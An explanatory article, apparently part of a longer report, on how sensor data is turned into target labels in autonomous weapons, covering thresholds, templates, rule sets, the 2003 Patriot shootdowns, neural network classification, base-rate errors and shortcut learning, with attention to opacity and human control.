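# Models that interpret sensor data in autonomous weapons, and the explanation of their outputs

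## What the sensors record and what the weapon must decide

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Armed forces also use decision-support systems, software that proposes or ranks targets and leaves the decision to attack to a person. Both rely on automatic target recognition, software that detects and labels objects in sensor data. The task is about as old as radar. Early operators learned to tell from the sound of the returning signal what sort of aircraft had reflected it. Software now does this work, and much of the newer software consists of neural networks, models that learn from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer.

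A sensor delivers numbers, such as the brightness of each point in an image or the strength of an echo. A model turns those numbers into a label like "military vehicle", usually with a score. Some systems may then use force immediately, while others may do so only after a person has looked at the label. The people who must approve the weapon, deploy it, and answer for its attacks will want to know why the model produced that label. With many current models, nobody can explain this step from measurement to label, not even the engineers who trained them.

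### What each sensor records

A camera records how much light reaches each point of a grid, normally in three colour bands. A model can use this to find an object's outline, colour and markings. A single picture does not measure distance directly, so a small object nearby and a large one far away can appear the same size. An ordinary camera records very little at night or through cloud.

A thermal infrared sensor records the heat radiation that objects give off. A running engine stands out in the dark, but ordinary painted markings are mostly hard to see because two colours of paint at the same temperature give off nearly the same radiation. The red cross on the side of an ambulance can be clear in a camera image but almost invisible in a thermal one.

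Radar sends out radio waves and records the echo. The delay gives the distance, and the shift in frequency (the Doppler effect) gives the speed towards or away from the antenna. Turning wheels, tracks and swinging arms add small shifts of their own, and researchers have used these patterns to tell wheeled vehicles from tracked ones and to count people in groups of up to three. Radar works in darkness and through cloud, but the echo varies considerably with the angle of view and doesn't record colour or lettering. An acoustic sensor records air pressure over time. Several microphones together give a rough direction, and a model can compare an engine's frequencies with stored ones. A parked vehicle makes no sound to compare, and on a busy road the sounds of different engines mix.

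Outlook India (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes autonomous weapons as using sensors to detect characteristics such as heat, movement, shape or speed. These are physical properties, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, requires an attacker to make a legal distinction between military objectives and civilian objects. An object can become a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use. Its nature often leaves physical traces, such as the shape of a tank, but its use often does not. A pickup truck that carries shells in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon may give the same readings both times.

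The ICRC (2026) has recommended that states restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature and prohibit those that target people directly. This would confine the weapons to the kind of target that a sensor has some chance of recording. Errors could still occur, because a civilian tractor can resemble an armoured vehicle in a poor thermal image.

People are harder to assess than vehicles. IHL protects a fighter who surrenders, and surrender depends on the person's intent. A camera can record raised arms, but whether they signal surrender, fear or a greeting depends on what happened before and who is nearby. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, add that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss features of the scene that count against attacking, because developers cannot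 train it on every factor that might matter.

A human pilot looking at a screen has the same pixels and must guess at intent too, so the problem lies partly in the sensor rather than the model. But the pilot may also have a radio call, a week of watching the same street or local knowledge to go on, and can often wait. Waiting matters because civilians may enter the area, or a person's legal status may change, between activation and the strike.

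### From detection to engagement

Suppose a drone with a thermal camera is flying over a road. The software first has to detect an object by separating a warm patch from the warm ground around it. A classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, then gives the patch a score for each class, for example 0.91 for "military vehicle", 0.07 for "civilian truck" and 0.02 for "other". These scores look like probabilities, but only testing can show whether the classifier is right 91 times in a hundred when it gives a score of 0.91.

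Tracking links the patches from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its course. Thirty frames of one truck from one angle give the system more views of it, but they are far from independent evidence, and a mistake in the first frame will probably recur in the rest. The software next compares the result with a target profile, the set of sensed features that the weapon treats as marking a target. The profile here might be "military vehicle, score above 0.9, moving, inside this area". If everything matches, the weapon engages the object by steering toward it, firing or detonating.

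Real systems reorder these steps or omit some. A simple munition may have no classifier and compare heat and size directly with the profile. In every arrangement, each step works only on the output of the step before it. If detection finds 90 of 100 tanks and the classifier labels 95% of those correctly, about 85 tanks reach the comparison with the profile correctly labeled. False positives also carry forward. If the classifier labels a civilian truck as a military vehicle, the comparison uses that label, and no later step checks the truck again unless the designers have added one that does.

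A person can be involved at several points in this chain, and always is at the beginning, when someone chooses the profile, the area and the hours. Military writers speak of a "human in the loop" when the system needs a person's approval before the next step, and of a "human on the loop" when the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal categories. A system can also combine human decisions with automatic steps. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new interceptor drone whose operator selects the target and gives the order to engage, after which the drone can guide itself and complete the attack.

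*Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), describes such a system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". A system still counts if a human operator has set the parameters of the target, so a commander who enters "tanks, in this valley, until noon" has still sent out an autonomous weapon. A system also counts if it can be used only to injure people or damage objects, despite the word "lethal" in the name. Agreement on the draft was provisional, and states extended the negotiation by two years in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

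The closing words about "the execution of these tasks" limit which human interventions count. Sari (2026) quotes another formulation, in which the group's chair wrote of weapons that engage a target "without intervention by a human operating the system". Under that wording, someone who flies a drone to the right district might argue that the weapon is not autonomous, because they are operating it. The December draft rules out most of that argument by counting only intervention in identifying, selecting and engaging the target. It would seem to cover a drone that people steer to an area and that then picks its own object to hit, which is how reporters described a Russian strike in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, but not the Ukrainian interceptor, at least while the operator actually selects the target.

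Decision-support systems also fall outside the definition, because a person decides on the attack. Unal and Richard (2024), in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, stress that the duty to comply with the law rests with humans when armed forces use such tools. However, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that software which fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, and that governments should update their definitions to match.

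How large a change this would be depends on the starting definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, describes a system that uses an "onboard weapon system", which suggests a single machine. The GGE on LAWS wording has no such limit. A server that selects targets and a separate drone that hits them could already be one "functionally integrated combination" if nobody intervenes in between. The definition depends on whether somebody intervenes, regardless of how much thought they give it.

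The December characterisation also does not mention artificial intelligence, so a munition with a fixed heat threshold can qualify as readily as one with a neural network. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), a position paper, considers this a defect and calls for separate treatment of AI-powered weapons, because they may misclassify targets under unfamiliar conditions and hide who is accountable. The broader wording has some merit, since a person misidentified by a crude heat sensor is no better off than one misidentified by a neural network. But the two kinds of weapon fail differently, and the difference is related to how opaque each one is.

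### Opacity, predictability and understandability

A system is opaque when people cannot tell how it gets from its input to its output. Wood and Rebera, drawing on a 2016 paper by the researcher Jenna Burrell, note that opacity can depend on the user as well as on the system. They also distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle.

A system is opaque in practice when someone with enough skill and time could understand it, but the people involved do not. An operator may lack the training, and even an expert may find the system too large to work through. An image-recognition network of ordinary size has some 25 million weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Reading them at one per second, eight hours a day, would take about 870 days, and developers may well have retrained the model several times by then.

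A system is opaque in principle when nobody, including its developers, can understand it. Wood and Rebera give several possible causes: people may not yet know the mathematics behind the system, its layers may have no meaning humans can identify, or it may rewrite its own program while running. They hold that virtually all models trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, and that small models and systems of hand-written rules are often transparent.

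The label "in principle" seems too strong for some of these causes. For example, researchers may work out the mathematics that nobody knows yet. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better training, more staff and slower updates all reduce opacity in practice, but none of them would help with a layer whose numbers correspond to nothing that a person has a word for.

Opacity is easy to confuse with unpredictability. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), distinguishes between predictability and understandability. A system is predictable if it does what people expect, and understandable if people can make sense of the reasons for what it does. UNIDIR's press release for the study, *Mystery Machines*, described "significant ambiguity" about what either word meant for an intelligent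 system. Recognizing that a system can have either property without the other removes much of this ambiguity.

Suppose a network labels pictures from a fixed camera at a floodlit airfield gate. Testers run a hundred thousand of these pictures through it, and it mislabels about two in every hundred, month after month. Its behaviour at that gate is quite predictable but not understandable, because the testers have no idea which features of the pictures produce the labels.

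A munition might be programmed to attack anything that is hotter than a certain temperature, longer than five metres and moving. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can foresee what the munition will attack on a public road the next afternoon, because that depends on who drives past, and a bus satisfies the rule as well as a tank does. An operator who activates a weapon with such a general target profile may not know which object it will attack or when.

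Predictability therefore depends on both the weapon and the place where it is used. The GGE on LAWS draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The measures it lists include limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. These limits narrow the circumstances in which the weapon operates, which can make an opaque model more predictable without making it less opaque. The draft also includes testing, training and "understandable human-machine interfaces", but no provision explicitly requires that anyone be able to explain an individual output.

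Limiting a weapon to narrow circumstances helps only as far as people know which circumstances matter, and an opaque model makes that harder to know. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) links unpredictable and potentially harmful outcomes to the quality, availability and bias of the data behind military AI. Someone who reads the one-line rule can work out before launch that buses are a problem. Testers of the airfield network learn which changes cause errors only when the errors appear. The cause might be snow, a new kind of lorry, or a replacement camera with slightly different colours.

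Wood and Rebera illustrate this with two versions of one example, in which an opaque model flags an unarmed person as a threat. In the first, a human must decide what to do next, reviews the footage, sees no weapon, and nothing happens. In the second, the same model is inside an autonomous weapon, perhaps out of radio range, and nobody can stop the attack. The comparison is fair, but it gives the reviewer clear video and enough time to watch it. A reviewer with only a radar track and a score has much less to check against, and Wood and Rebera themselves warn that a person in the loop may be unable to intervene usefully. They also object to saying that machines "decide", and prefer "execute processes". On that view, people made every decision in the second version earlier, when they set the profile and launched the weapon without knowing which mistakes it would make.

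### How often a flag is right

Even a model with a well-known error rate can mislead the people who rely on it. Suppose that 10,000 vehicles use a road and 100 of them are military. A classifier flags 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the civilian ones, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags 95 military vehicles and 495 civilian ones, so only about 16% of the flagged vehicles are military.

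This surprises most people, because "95%" sounds like the chance that a flagged vehicle is military. It is the chance that a military vehicle gets a flag. To get from one to the other one needs the base rate, the share of military vehicles in the traffic. If *b* is the base rate, *s* the share of military vehicles that the model flags and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = *s* × *b* / (*s* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

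With *s* at 95% and *f* at 5% throughout, the same model on 10,000 vehicles gives very different results on different roads:

| Military share of traffic | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

Overall accuracy is also misleading. On the road where 1% of traffic is military, the model labels 95% of all vehicles correctly, but a model that never flagged any vehicle as military would label 99% correctly.

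The figures are illustrative and do not describe any fielded weapon. A defender of such weapons can fairly say that no competent commander would send one to hunt on an ordinary road. Commanders choose areas where intelligence puts enemy vehicles, and on an empty stretch of front line the top row of the table may be more realistic. This is a good argument for tight limits on area and time, but it makes the weapon's safety depend on the base rate, which the model does not measure and which can change. If families start to flee along that stretch while the weapon is overhead, the base rate drops and the weapon wrongly flags more vehicles, even though its software has not changed. The false-positive rate may also rise if the fleeing cars look unlike those in the test data.

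For 95% of flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the model's false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.05%, or from 495 false flags to about five among the 9,900 civilian vehicles. To confirm a rate that low, testers need many thousands of civilian examples from conditions like those on the road.

The effect of the 495 false flags depends on whether a person reviews them. In a decision-support system, a reviewer checks them along with the 95 correct ones. At two minutes each, the 590 flags take almost twenty hours to review, and the reviewer has to catch the mistakes, which make up roughly five in six. If an autonomous weapon treats every flag as a match, is limited to ten engagements, and can't tell good flags from bad, on average about eight of its ten attacks would be on civilian vehicles.

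## Thresholds, templates and written rules

In the oldest kinds of classifier, an engineer writes down what counts as a target, and the software checks each sensor reading against it. The criterion may be a minimum signal strength, a stored picture or a list of conditions. A neural network has no written criterion that a person could read.

### Thresholds that follow the noise

A radar receiver picks up a signal even when no target is present, because rain, waves, the ground and its own electronics all contribute. The software therefore has to decide which echoes are strong enough to count as detections. The simplest method is a fixed threshold, but a level that suits a calm sea can produce thousands of false detections in a storm.

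Engineers adjust a radar's detection threshold to the background noise. The software divides the distance along the radar beam into short cells. To test one cell, it averages the power in the cells on either side, multiplies that average by a constant, and reports a detection if the tested cell's power exceeds the result. Engineers call this constant false alarm rate detection, because in uniform noise the share of empty cells that trigger a detection stays constant when the noise level changes.

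If the software averages *N* neighbouring cells of ordinary random noise, and the designer accepts a probability *P* that an empty cell triggers a detection, the constant is

*N* × (*P*^(−1/*N*) − 1).

With 16 neighbouring cells and a false-detection probability of one in a million, the threshold is about 22 times the average noise. When the average noise is 2 units, the threshold is 44, and an echo of 60 counts as a detection. When rain raises the average to 4, the threshold rises to 88 and the same echo no longer counts. A radar that tests a million cells in each sweep will still report about one empty cell per sweep as a detection.

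Anyone can redo this arithmetic, but it assumes that the neighbouring cells resemble the one under test, which isn't true along a coast. Strong echoes from the land raise the threshold for the water beside it, so the radar can miss a boat. Weak echoes from the water lower the threshold for the land, so the radar can report a bare hillside as a target. Engineers call these unwanted echoes clutter. Stray transmissions can also produce false targets. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War a radar problem led Patriot air defence missiles to fire at phantom targets, and that an Army official later pointed to electronic noise from American equipment.

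### Matching a stored template

A detection only marks a cell as stronger than its surroundings. To identify the object, software can compare its image with stored pictures, or templates. The usual method subtracts each picture's average brightness, multiplies the two pictures pixel by pixel, adds up the products and scales the sum to a number between −1 and 1, called the correlation.

A simple template might be four pixels in a row with brightness 1, 5, 5, 1. An image reading 11, 15, 15, 11 has a correlation of 1 with it, because only the overall brightness differs. An image reading 1, 1, 5, 5 has a correlation of 0, although it contains the same bright object one pixel further along. Real templates have far more pixels, but the arithmetic is the same.

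The method therefore works well when the day is brighter, but poorly when the vehicle has shifted or turned in the image. Software can handle a shift by sliding the template across the image, but a turned vehicle needs another template. Covering just ten types of vehicle from 36 directions and three heights takes 1,080 templates, and each additional template increases the chance that something harmless will match.

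Some template always matches best, even when the object is outside the template set, and the best match for a combine harvester may be a tank. Designers therefore require a minimum correlation. If they set it too low, the software accepts the harvester, but if they set it too high, it misses a tank with its turret turned. After either error, an engineer can compare the image with the template and see which pixels raised the score.

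### One track through a set of rules

Air defence software can also apply rules to measured properties such as speed, height and course. It usually combines these with identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system in which a ground station sends a signal and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies.

The rules below are fictitious and simpler than any real set. A radar is tracking an object 40 km away at a height of 7,000 metres. The object flies at 240 metres per second, descends at 12 metres per second, and is 6 degrees off a direct course to the battery, the unit that operates the radar and missiles.

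| Line | Rule | Reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If it replies to IFF, label it "friend" and stop | No reply | Go to line 2 |
| 2 | If it flies slower than 150 m/s, label it "aircraft" and stop | 240 m/s | Go to line 3 |
| 3 | If it is above 12,000 m, label it "aircraft" and stop | 7,000 m | Go to line 4 |
| 4 | If it loses less than 5 m of height per second, label it "aircraft" and stop | 12 m/s | Go to line 5 |
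| 5 | If its course is more than 10° off the line to the battery, label it "aircraft" and stop | 6° | Go to line 6 |
| 6 | Label it "missile attacking this battery" | | Label given |

This is a complete explanation of the output, because nothing else went into the label. The table also shows exactly what the label would have been for any other measurements. If the object had turned five degrees further away, for example, line 5 would have labelled it an aircraft.

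The label may still be wrong, because an airliner with a dead transponder, starting its descent to an airport beyond the battery, would give the same readings. At 240 metres per second it would cover the 40 km in 167 seconds and lose 2,000 metres of height, so it would pass about 5,000 metres above the battery. No line in the table tests whether the object's path ends near the battery. A careful reader can find that gap before anyone fires a missile, and an engineer can close it by adding a line or by requiring a steeper descent in line 4. But a steeper limit would miss missiles that approach at a shallow angle. The engineer chose five metres per second with certain missiles in mind, and the table doesn't include the reason for that choice.

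### Fielded weapons that work this way

Many weapons in service use written criteria. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and others mount on ships to stop missiles seconds before impact. Once its crew has set it to automatic, it can search, track and fire by itself. Its criteria concern motion, such as whether an object is approaching, how fast, and whether it could still hit the ship. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles compare camera images of the ground with stored ones, but they do this to correct their course, not to recognise vehicles.

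The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area, seeks radar signals and dives onto their source. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* dates its deployment to the late 1980s and treats it as an early autonomous weapon that behaves predictably because its tracking functions are simple. The kind of signal it will track is predictable, but which radar will be transmitting when it arrives, and who will be standing beside that radar, depend on where it is used, as with the munition that can't tell a bus from a tank.

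Air defence systems are the largest group. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, cite a count of at least 89 militaries operating such systems, and catalogue 28 systems with automated or autonomous features. They argue that these features have moved operators from active control to passive supervision, often with too little time or information to supervise well. Their cases include the Patriot.

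### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires at aircraft and incoming missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) worked with air defence for more than 35 years as an Army psychologist and officer. In *Patriot Wars*, he reports that the automatic logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated a very high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

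Studies that Hawley worked on found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft because it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode. Confidence in the mode grew after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, but the paper changed nothing.

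During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft but could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry into the loss of a British Tornado to a Patriot missile. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. The pilot had just begun his descent and was at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 metres). A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute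 to decide, and they launched. The missile killed the pilot and the navigator instantly.

The software had applied its criteria correctly, but they were "very broad" because its programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A Tornado descending without an IFF reply met all of the criteria. The board thought they should have been much tighter and matched to the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that the rules of engagement, which set out when a crew may fire, were too weak to stop the crew from firing on a friendly aircraft that the system had labelled a missile.

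IFF failed both in the aircraft and on the ground. The board concluded that the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and that some such faults triggered no cockpit warning. The crew had procedures for flying without IFF but no reason to use them. The battery's equipment for encrypted Mode 4 queries worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used.

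The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training used generic threats and included little practice with false alarms. According to the Ministry of Defence, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

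The American findings were narrower. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command blamed the transponder for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed its rules and procedures and had not been negligent. The junior British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and listed the transponder, the broad criteria and the rules of engagement as factors. The British account seems better. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, as the board accepted, but rules that allow an aircraft to be classified as an incoming missile because its transponder is silent are also a weakness.

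On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, flying back to their carrier. According to Central Command's summary, reported in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), a Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later another battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". The command centre ordered two launches, and the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

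Those reports may have shared a cause, although they seemed like independent confirmation. The summary did not explain how operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference between radars and says there was no ballistic missile. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, the physicist Theodore Postol proposes a mechanism in which two similar radars following one object create a "ghost" target, but he offers it as a guess, not a finding.

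The accounts also differ on the launch. Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders kept Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone would check before a missile was launched. The officer at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order was enough to make them fire. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile that did not exist and found the F/A-18. If this is right, the officer either did not know or had forgotten a simple rule about how the system's modes worked.

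### What the crews understood

The Defense Science Board credits Patriot with eight successes and one probable success against nine ballistic missiles, its intended targets. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same month, so two mistaken engagements amount to about one per 20,000 flights, though not every flight passed within Patriot's view. Yet the U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly aircraft at 18% of engagements, or two of eleven. As in the road example, this is a base-rate problem, because friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that even a low error rate per flight produced a large share of the engagements.

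A printout of the rules probably would not have saved the Tornado. A trace like the table above would have correctly listed a suitable speed, a descent, a course towards the battery and no IFF reply. A crew with one minute to act might have taken it as further proof that the aircraft was a missile. They needed to know that the same readings also fitted an aircraft coming in to land at a nearby base, and that the criteria described missiles from all over the world.

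Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful human control, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fell short on all of them. Operators need to understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, but this crew had trained on generic threats. They need to understand the situation, but the crew had little more than a radio relay. They also need to be able to question the machine, but the Army had taught the crew to trust it. The software worked as written, and the crew "did what they had been trained to do", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) applies a method of accident analysis that separates reliability from safety, because highly reliable software can still be dangerous.

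Patriot's rules were opaque in practice but not in principle. People with time and access could read them, which helped the British inquiry identify the faulty criteria and say how to change them. The crew did not have that time, and their screen showed them a symbol instead of the rules.

Part of the gap concerned the surrounding airspace and would remain with any kind of model. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had resumed operations there three days earlier and had not helped plan that day's strikes.

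After 2003, the Defense Science Board called for more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training. Hawley reports that the Army now teaches operators how to query the system about its classifications, but has not substantially lengthened their training. Incidents like those in 2003 still occurred in tests of Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

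## Neural networks trained on images and radar returns

The British inquiry could trace the Tornado's loss to particular criteria because programmers had written them down. A neural network has no written criteria. Engineers choose its structure and collect example pictures, and a training procedure sets the millions of numbers that turn a picture into a label. Each step is simple arithmetic that anyone could check, but the steps rarely correspond to anything a person would give as a reason.

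### From pixels to a label

A convolutional network, the usual image classifier of the 2010s and still a common one, starts with a small patch of the picture, often three pixels by three. It multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds the nine products. The nine weights make a filter. For example, a filter might have −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On a patch whose columns have brightness 2, 2 and 9, the sum is 3 × 9 − 3 × 2 = 21, and on an evenly lit patch it is 0. The filter therefore responds to a vertical edge that is brighter on the right. If the left side is brighter, the sum is negative, and most networks replace negative sums with zero.

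The network slides the filter across the whole picture and records the sum at every position, which gives a new grid showing where such edges lie. Stanford University's course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks* use the example of a 32-by-32-pixel picture in three colours, which a layer of 12 filters turns into 12 new grids. If each filter covers three by three pixels in all three colours, it has 27 weights, and the layer has only 324. The next layer applies its own filters to the 12 grids, so each of its sums depends on a five-by-five area of the original picture. Other layers shrink the grids, which widens that area further, and after dozens of layers a single number can depend on the whole picture.

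People can usually describe what the filters in the first layer respond to, such as edges or changes of colour. A filter twenty layers in responds to a combination of the outputs of hundreds of earlier filters, and often no word such as "turret" or "wheel" describes that combination.

The same network can process radar images. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) combines the echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects along its path into an image of the ground, in which stronger echoes appear brighter. Researchers often copy this grey image into all three colour channels of a network built for photographs.

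The last layer computes one more weighted sum for each class, the class score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. If *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the scores of *k* classes, the share of class *i* is

*p*ᵢ = *e*^*z*ᵢ / (*e*^*z*₁ + … + *e*^*z*ₖ),

where *e* is about 2.718. Suppose a network knows three classes and gives a picture the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1:

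| Class | Score | *e* to the power of the score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.66 |
| Truck | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| Bus | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.10 |

The exponentials add up to about 11.2, and each share is one exponential divided by that total. The tank's share of 0.66 depends on the scale of the scores, so it is not necessarily a 66% chance that the object is a tank. If training had produced scores twice as large, 4.0, 2.0 and 0.2, the order of the classes would be the same but the tank's share would be 0.86. A target profile that requires a share above 0.9 therefore depends on a scale that results from training and that nobody set deliberately.

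### Objects of no known class

Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores. If the network gives a combine harvester scores of −8.0, −9.0 and −9.9, the shares are again 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. Such low scores might have been a warning that the harvester resembles none of the classes, but softmax discards that information. An unknown object can also get a high share for one class. With scores of 3.5, 0.5 and 0.2, the network would classify the harvester as a tank with a share of 0.92.

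Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get a low share for every class. They also found that rejecting inputs whose highest share falls below a minimum helps somewhat, but is a weak way to filter out unknown objects. Adding a class called "other" helps with the objects that developers thought to photograph, but it can't cover everything that might drive down a road.

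Bendale and Boult's method for rejecting unknown objects uses a network's scores before softmax. For each class, it averages the scores of the training pictures that the network labelled correctly. If a new picture's scores are unusually far from the average for its apparent class, the method moves some of the probability to "unknown". In one of their examples, an ordinary network labelled a picture of rocks as a baseball. The method rejects many errors of this kind, but they acknowledge that an unknown object closely related to a known class may not be different enough to reject. A tractor that resembles an armoured vehicle is such an object.

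Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured a related failure on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle. In one experiment, the network trained on images of 30 types at viewing angles of 15° and 60° below the horizontal, but on images of the other ten types only at 15°. When tested at 60°, it labelled those ten types correctly 9% of the time and assigned 89.5% of their images to one of the other 30 types. Uniform guessing would have assigned 75% of the images to those 30. Accuracy had been 22% when the network trained on no 60° images at all, so adding them for only 30 types made it worse at recognizing the other ten. It labelled the 30 types correctly 69% of the time at 60°, and a user who checked only those would think it fairly competent at that angle.

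Shaya proposes a simple safeguard that uses the radar's viewing angle, which is always known. Software can compare this angle with those in the training set for each candidate vehicle type and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. This would catch missing angles, but not a vehicle that is missing from the training set.

### How training sets the weights

Developers start with a collection of labelled pictures and a network whose weights are either random or taken from an earlier network. The training software runs a picture through the network and computes a penalty, called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the share the network gave to the correct class. If the picture in the table was a truck, the loss is −ln 0.24, or about 1.4. With a share of 0.95 for the truck, the loss would have been about 0.05.

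The software then works backwards from the loss, one layer at a time, and calculates how much the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger. Engineers call this backpropagation. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For the three scores in the table, the rates of change are 0.66, −0.76 and 0.10, which are the shares minus the correct answer (0, 1, 0). If one step subtracted half of each rate from its score, the scores would become 1.67, 1.38 and 0.05, and the truck's share would rise from 0.24 to 0.38.

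Real steps are much smaller, and they change weights that the network also uses for every other picture. A step that improves the result for this truck may worsen it for a bus. Training repeats the process over thousands or millions of pictures, usually going through the set many times, until the loss stops falling.

An engineer chose every limit in the fictitious rules for the radar track, but nobody chose the individual weights in a network. The engineers wrote the code that slides the filters, computes the loss and adjusts the weights, and the same code could train a network to distinguish breeds of dog. The rule that separates tanks from trucks exists only as the combined effect of all the weights.

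Somebody could still print out the computation for one picture, like the six-line table for the radar track. For an ordinary network of 25 million weights, the printout would contain about four billion multiplications, none with a heading like "descends too slowly". Retraining the network with different random settings would also produce different weights, often with almost the same accuracy. Shaya trained one network three times on a standard set of military vehicles, and the accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point.

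*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) observes that people need machine learning for complex problems because they mostly cannot formalise the solution they want. If engineers could write down what makes a tank look like a tank from every side and in every light, they would probably use that description directly. Because they cannot, they train a network and have no written rule to inspect.

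### Shortcuts

Training lowers a network's loss using any pattern in the examples that helps, so the network may come to rely on a feature that merely appeared alongside the target in the training images. Geirhos and colleagues use the term "shortcut" for a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

They showed this with a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned their positions. A network could classify the original pictures correctly in at least three ways, by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller.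 The researchers wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the others.

Larger networks behave similarly. One network recognised cows well on grass but poorly elsewhere. Another detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did worse than expected on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, in some cases from a metal marker on the scan, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

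A network trained to recognize military vehicles can learn to detect their surroundings instead. If most of the military trucks in a training set stood on dirt tracks and most of the civilian ones on asphalt, the network could lower its loss by detecting dirt. It would then do well on test pictures from the same collection but flag a farmer's truck on a dirt track as military. Shaya found a real case in radar images, where networks could often identify a vehicle after it had been blanked out. Researchers have also long told a story about an army network that was supposed to find tanks and learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, but it is probably untrue, and Geirhos and colleagues list it as the "tank legend".

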